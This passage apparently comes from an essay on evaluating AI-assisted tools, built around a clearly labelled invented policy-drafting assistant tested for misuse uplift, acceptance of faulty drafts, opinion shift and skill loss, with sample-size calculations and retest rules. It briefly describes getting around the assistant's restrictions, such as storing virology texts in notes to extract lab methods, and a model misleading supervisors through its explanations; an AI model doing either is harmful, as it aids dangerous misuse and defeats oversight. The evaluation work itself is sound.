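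The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems were much weaker than today's. Only about 10% of the results came from creative tasks, which are the closest to drafting an argument. A later trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, published in October 2024, used a more capable model. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who used GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone, which fits the meta-analysis. But they did hardly better than the physicians without it, whereas people in the meta-analysis tended to gain more from AI when it was better than they were.

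### An invented example: an assistant for notes and arguments

A developer could use tests of this kind to set a threshold for an everyday cognitive tool. The product in this example and all its test results are invented. The product is an assistant for people who write policy recommendations for local councils. It stores a user's notes, finds the ones relevant to a question, and drafts an argument from them. It runs on a general language model.

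The company sets a separate limit for each of four harms, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. For each harm, it calculates a 95% upper bound, which is the largest effect reasonably consistent with the results. The product passes only if every bound is within its limit, so an inconclusive test counts as a failure.

The company tests for misuse with a proxy task, in which novices plan a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a dangerous one. It randomly assigns 200 novices to use only the internet and another 200 to use the internet and the assistant, along with the most effective known prompts for getting around its restrictions. To pass, the assistant must raise the success rate by no more than 10 percentage points.

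To test whether users accept wrong advice, the company gives each person 20 drafts and plants a serious error in five of them, such as a misquoted note or a conclusion that the notes don't support. Users may accept at most 30% of the faulty drafts. Someone who rejected everything would meet this limit, so users must also accept at least 80% of the sound drafts.

The other two tests take eight weeks. One group uses the assistant for its ordinary work, and a comparison group uses a simple search function to find its notes. Before and after the trial, both groups rate their agreement with ten policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100. The company has already recorded the model's view of each position. The assistant's users may move at most 4 points further towards the model's views than the comparison group. In the British experiments, one conversation with an AI system told to persuade moved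 people by about 13 points, although most of that effect faded.

At the end, everyone writes an argument from an unfamiliar folder of notes without any AI. Graders who don't know who used the assistant mark each argument out of 100. The average score of the assistant's users must be no more than 5 points below the comparison group's.

These limits are value judgements. The company can't determine by experiment how much loss of skill is acceptable in return for a useful tool, but it can publish its choice so that others can dispute it.

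### How many people the skill test needs

The company needs enough people in the skill test to distinguish a product that doesn't lower scores from one that lowers them by exactly 5 points. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. The company wants the first product to have an 80% chance of passing and the second to have a 5% chance.

With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 15 × √(2/n). The 5% requirement means that the observed loss must be at least 1.645 standard errors below 5 points. For a harmless product to have an 80% chance of meeting that requirement, there must be another 0.842 standard errors between the cut-off and zero. Together these distances have to equal the 5-point margin:

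(1.645 + 0.842) × 15 × √(2/n) = 5,

so

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × 15² / 5² ≈ 111.3.

The company therefore needs 112 people in each group. If it expects a fifth of participants to drop out, it should recruit 140 per group. A stricter margin of 2.5 points would require four times as many people.

With 112 people per group, the standard error is about 2.0 points, and the product passes only if its users score less than 1.7 points below the comparison group. A product that caused a true loss of 2 points would be well within the limit but would fail about 56% of the time. Testing 310 people per group would give it an 80% chance of passing.

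The product also has to pass the other tests. If a harmless product had an 80% chance of passing each of the four, and the results were independent, it would have only a 41% chance of passing them all. The company could raise the overall chance to 80% by designing each test so that a harmless product has about a 95% chance of passing, which would take about 190 people per group for the skill test. A product that is over the limit on any one harm would still have at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that harm, and therefore at most a 5% chance of passing all four.

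### A version that passes and a version that fails

The company tests two versions of the assistant that use the same language model. The draft-first version writes a complete argument as soon as the user enters a question. The position-first version asks users to write down their own view and reasons. It then finds notes for and against that view and drafts an argument, showing the original passage next to each claim.

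Each result in the table is the company's best estimate, followed by the upper bound in brackets. The bounds assume 112 people per group in every test except the misuse test. They also assume standard deviations of 25 points for faulty drafts accepted and 10 points for change of opinion.

| Harm | Limit | Position-first | Draft-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra success on the harmful proxy task | 10 points | 2 (7.1) | 3 (8.2) |
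| Faulty drafts accepted | 30% | 22% (26%) | 41% (45%) |
| Change of opinion towards the model's views | 4 points | 1.0 (3.2) | 2.6 (4.8) |
| Loss of unaided skill after eight weeks | 5 points | 0.8 (4.1) | 4.5 (7.8) |

The position-first version passes and the draft-first version fails, even though both use the same model. The best estimates of the draft-first version's effects on opinion and skill are within the limits, but it fails those tests because the company can't rule out effects larger than it allows.

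Users accepted 90% of the sound drafts from the position-first version and 93% from the draft-first version. If 5% of drafts were faulty in real use, then out of every 100 drafts, users would reject 9.5 sound ones and accept 1.1 faulty ones with the position-first version, compared with 6.65 and 2.05 with the draft-first version. The draft-first version would therefore lead to fewer mistakes overall. The position-first version is better on this measure only if accepting a faulty draft is more than three times as bad as rejecting a sound one. That is plausible for a recommendation that will affect a whole town, but a company selling the same assistant for planning birthday parties could reasonably choose a looser limit.

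### What would trigger a new test

The results apply only to the product the company tested, and software of this kind changes often. FDA's discussion paper lists several parts of a generative AI device that may change over time, including the underlying model, its prompts, the way it retrieves information, its guardrails and its interface. The company could decide in advance which tests each change requires:

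- If it replaces or retrains the underlying model, it repeats all four tests.
- If it changes the prompts, the search for notes or the interface, it repeats the tests for wrong advice, opinion and skill.
- If it changes the guardrails, gives the assistant access to the web or other software, or learns of a new way around its restrictions, it repeats the misuse test.
- If it sells the assistant to a new kind of user, such as schoolchildren, it tests that group separately.
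- If users start accepting drafts unedited much more often than they did in the trial, it repeats the test for wrong advice.

The company would also need to repeat the long trial from time to time even if nothing had changed, since eight weeks can't show what happens after two years of daily use.

An eight-week trial may take longer than the interval between updates. The company could run the short tests before releasing an update, start the long trial at the same time, and withdraw the update if it failed the trial. Mondaq reports that FDA is considering a similar trade-off, accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and relying more on monitoring afterwards. This approach is reasonable for a gradual loss of skill, which the company can detect early and users may be able to reverse. It would be a poor approach to misuse, because the harm may be irreversible.

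### Abilities that the interface hides

An assistant for notes that is built on a general model still has that model's abilities, even though it may look like a narrow system. Suppose that novices using the underlying model directly succeeded at the proxy task 31% of the time, compared with 10% for those with only the internet and 12% for those with the position-first version. The assistant's low result would then come from its restrictions, and the company could not use the inability argument for the model itself. It would have to argue that the safeguards are strong enough, and keep looking for ways around them.

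These ways are hard to rule out because users can put almost anything into their notes. Someone could save chapters of a virology textbook and ask the assistant to draft an argument for the best laboratory method, which has the same form as a request to argue for the best method of road repair. The FDA has noticed the same problem in medicine, where a device that accepts open-ended requests is hard to confine to its intended use.

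*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should assess a general-purpose model as part of the wider system in which people use it. It points out that safety cases for frontier models mostly examine dangerous abilities apart from any particular use, whereas older safety engineering assesses whether a system is acceptably safe for a specific purpose and setting. The invented company needs both kinds of evidence. Tests of the underlying model would show how much harm could follow if the restrictions failed, and tests of the assistant would show how it affects ordinary users. The company that trained the model is best placed to run the first kind, but it can't run the second for every product that other companies build with it.

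The company could also build the product with fewer capabilities to hide. It could compare the capability profiles of several models and choose one that is good at understanding text but weak in biology. It could also make part of the product a bounded system, whose limits follow from its design. For example, a search function that only displays passages from the user's own notes can't reveal anything the user hasn't saved. The drafting function has no such limit, so the company could turn it off for users who need only the search.

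### When people are measured with their tools

OpenAI proposes limits on AI relative to human ability, but does not say whether people may use AI tools when their ability is measured. If they may, the limits could become almost meaningless.

Suppose a rule allows a model to score at most 10 points higher than people on some test. People score 60 alone, a new model scores 80, and people who use that model score 78. If the baseline is people working alone, the highest permitted score is 70 and the model is over the limit. If the baseline is people using the model, the highest permitted score is 88 and the model is allowed. Under this second baseline, a successor that scores 95 is also allowed if people who use it score 90.

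A person working with a model can generally copy its answer, so the pair need never score much below the model alone. The meta-analysis and the trial with physicians show that when an AI system is better than the person, the pair often scores below the system because people override good advice. A limit based on how well people perform with the model would therefore restrict the developer only when the model is hard to use well.

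A regulator could avoid this by measuring people without AI, or with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI does when it compares biological help with the tools of 2021. But if people's unaided skills decline because they use AI every day, a limit based on new volunteers would fall even though the models had not become more dangerous. Keeping the original volunteers' scores would prevent this, but the test may stop measuring skills that people still need.

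It makes sense to count some tools if the limit is meant to keep people in control of AI, because control depends on how well people can supervise a model, and supervisors will have software to help them. The regulator could include those tools as long as they don't depend on the model it is assessing, since a model that could mislead a person could also do so through its own explanations.

The invented company's skill test would face the same difficulty, because everyone in the comparison group may use other AI tools at home. If both groups lost skill at the same rate, they would score the same and the assistant would pass. The company can ask the comparison group to avoid AI for eight weeks, but it can't undo years of earlier use. It should keep the first trial's questions and marked answers, and check whether later groups score lower than the original comparison group.

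### Different access for different users

A limit that is right for a specialist may be wrong for a beginner, so regulators and companies could set different limits for different users. The FDA's rule already does this in a simple way, since software that is exempt when it advises clinicians counts as a device when it advises patients.

Toh and Jain propose three tiers of access for AI in general. Anyone could use systems meant for learning, even anonymously, and developers would keep those systems' capabilities low. Researchers and businesses could use more capable systems for exploration, with registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. Only vetted organisations could use frontier systems, and the provider would record every use.

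An independent body would assign each system to a tier based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these indicated different tiers, the highest would apply, so a developer could not move a frontier model into the learning tier by advertising it to schools.

Under this scheme, the position-first assistant could be placed in the most restricted tier because of its underlying model, despite passing all four tests. That would be justified if people could easily get around the assistant's restrictions, but it would deny a fairly safe product to many people who could use it well. The provider would also have to log the use of a tool that holds people's private notes and half-formed opinions. The company could avoid most of this by switching to a less capable model and retesting the product. A weaker model might make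 more mistakes, but some users would accept them.

The tiers are designed mainly to prevent misuse and accidents with powerful systems, so they are less suited to preventing harm to the user. One ranking of users can't serve both purposes. A vetted expert could do more damage with a dangerous model than an honest beginner, who poses little danger to others. But the expert may also be better at noticing the model's errors, and the beginner may be the person most likely to accept a faulty draft.

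The invented company could instead offer each version only to the groups for which it passed. If the draft-first version met the limits among people with ten years' experience of policy work, the company could offer it to them and give everyone else the position-first version. It would need a separate skill test of experienced users, with about 112 people per group, because an average across all users could hide large differences between them. The company should not assume that experience protects these users, since even the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram study were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.
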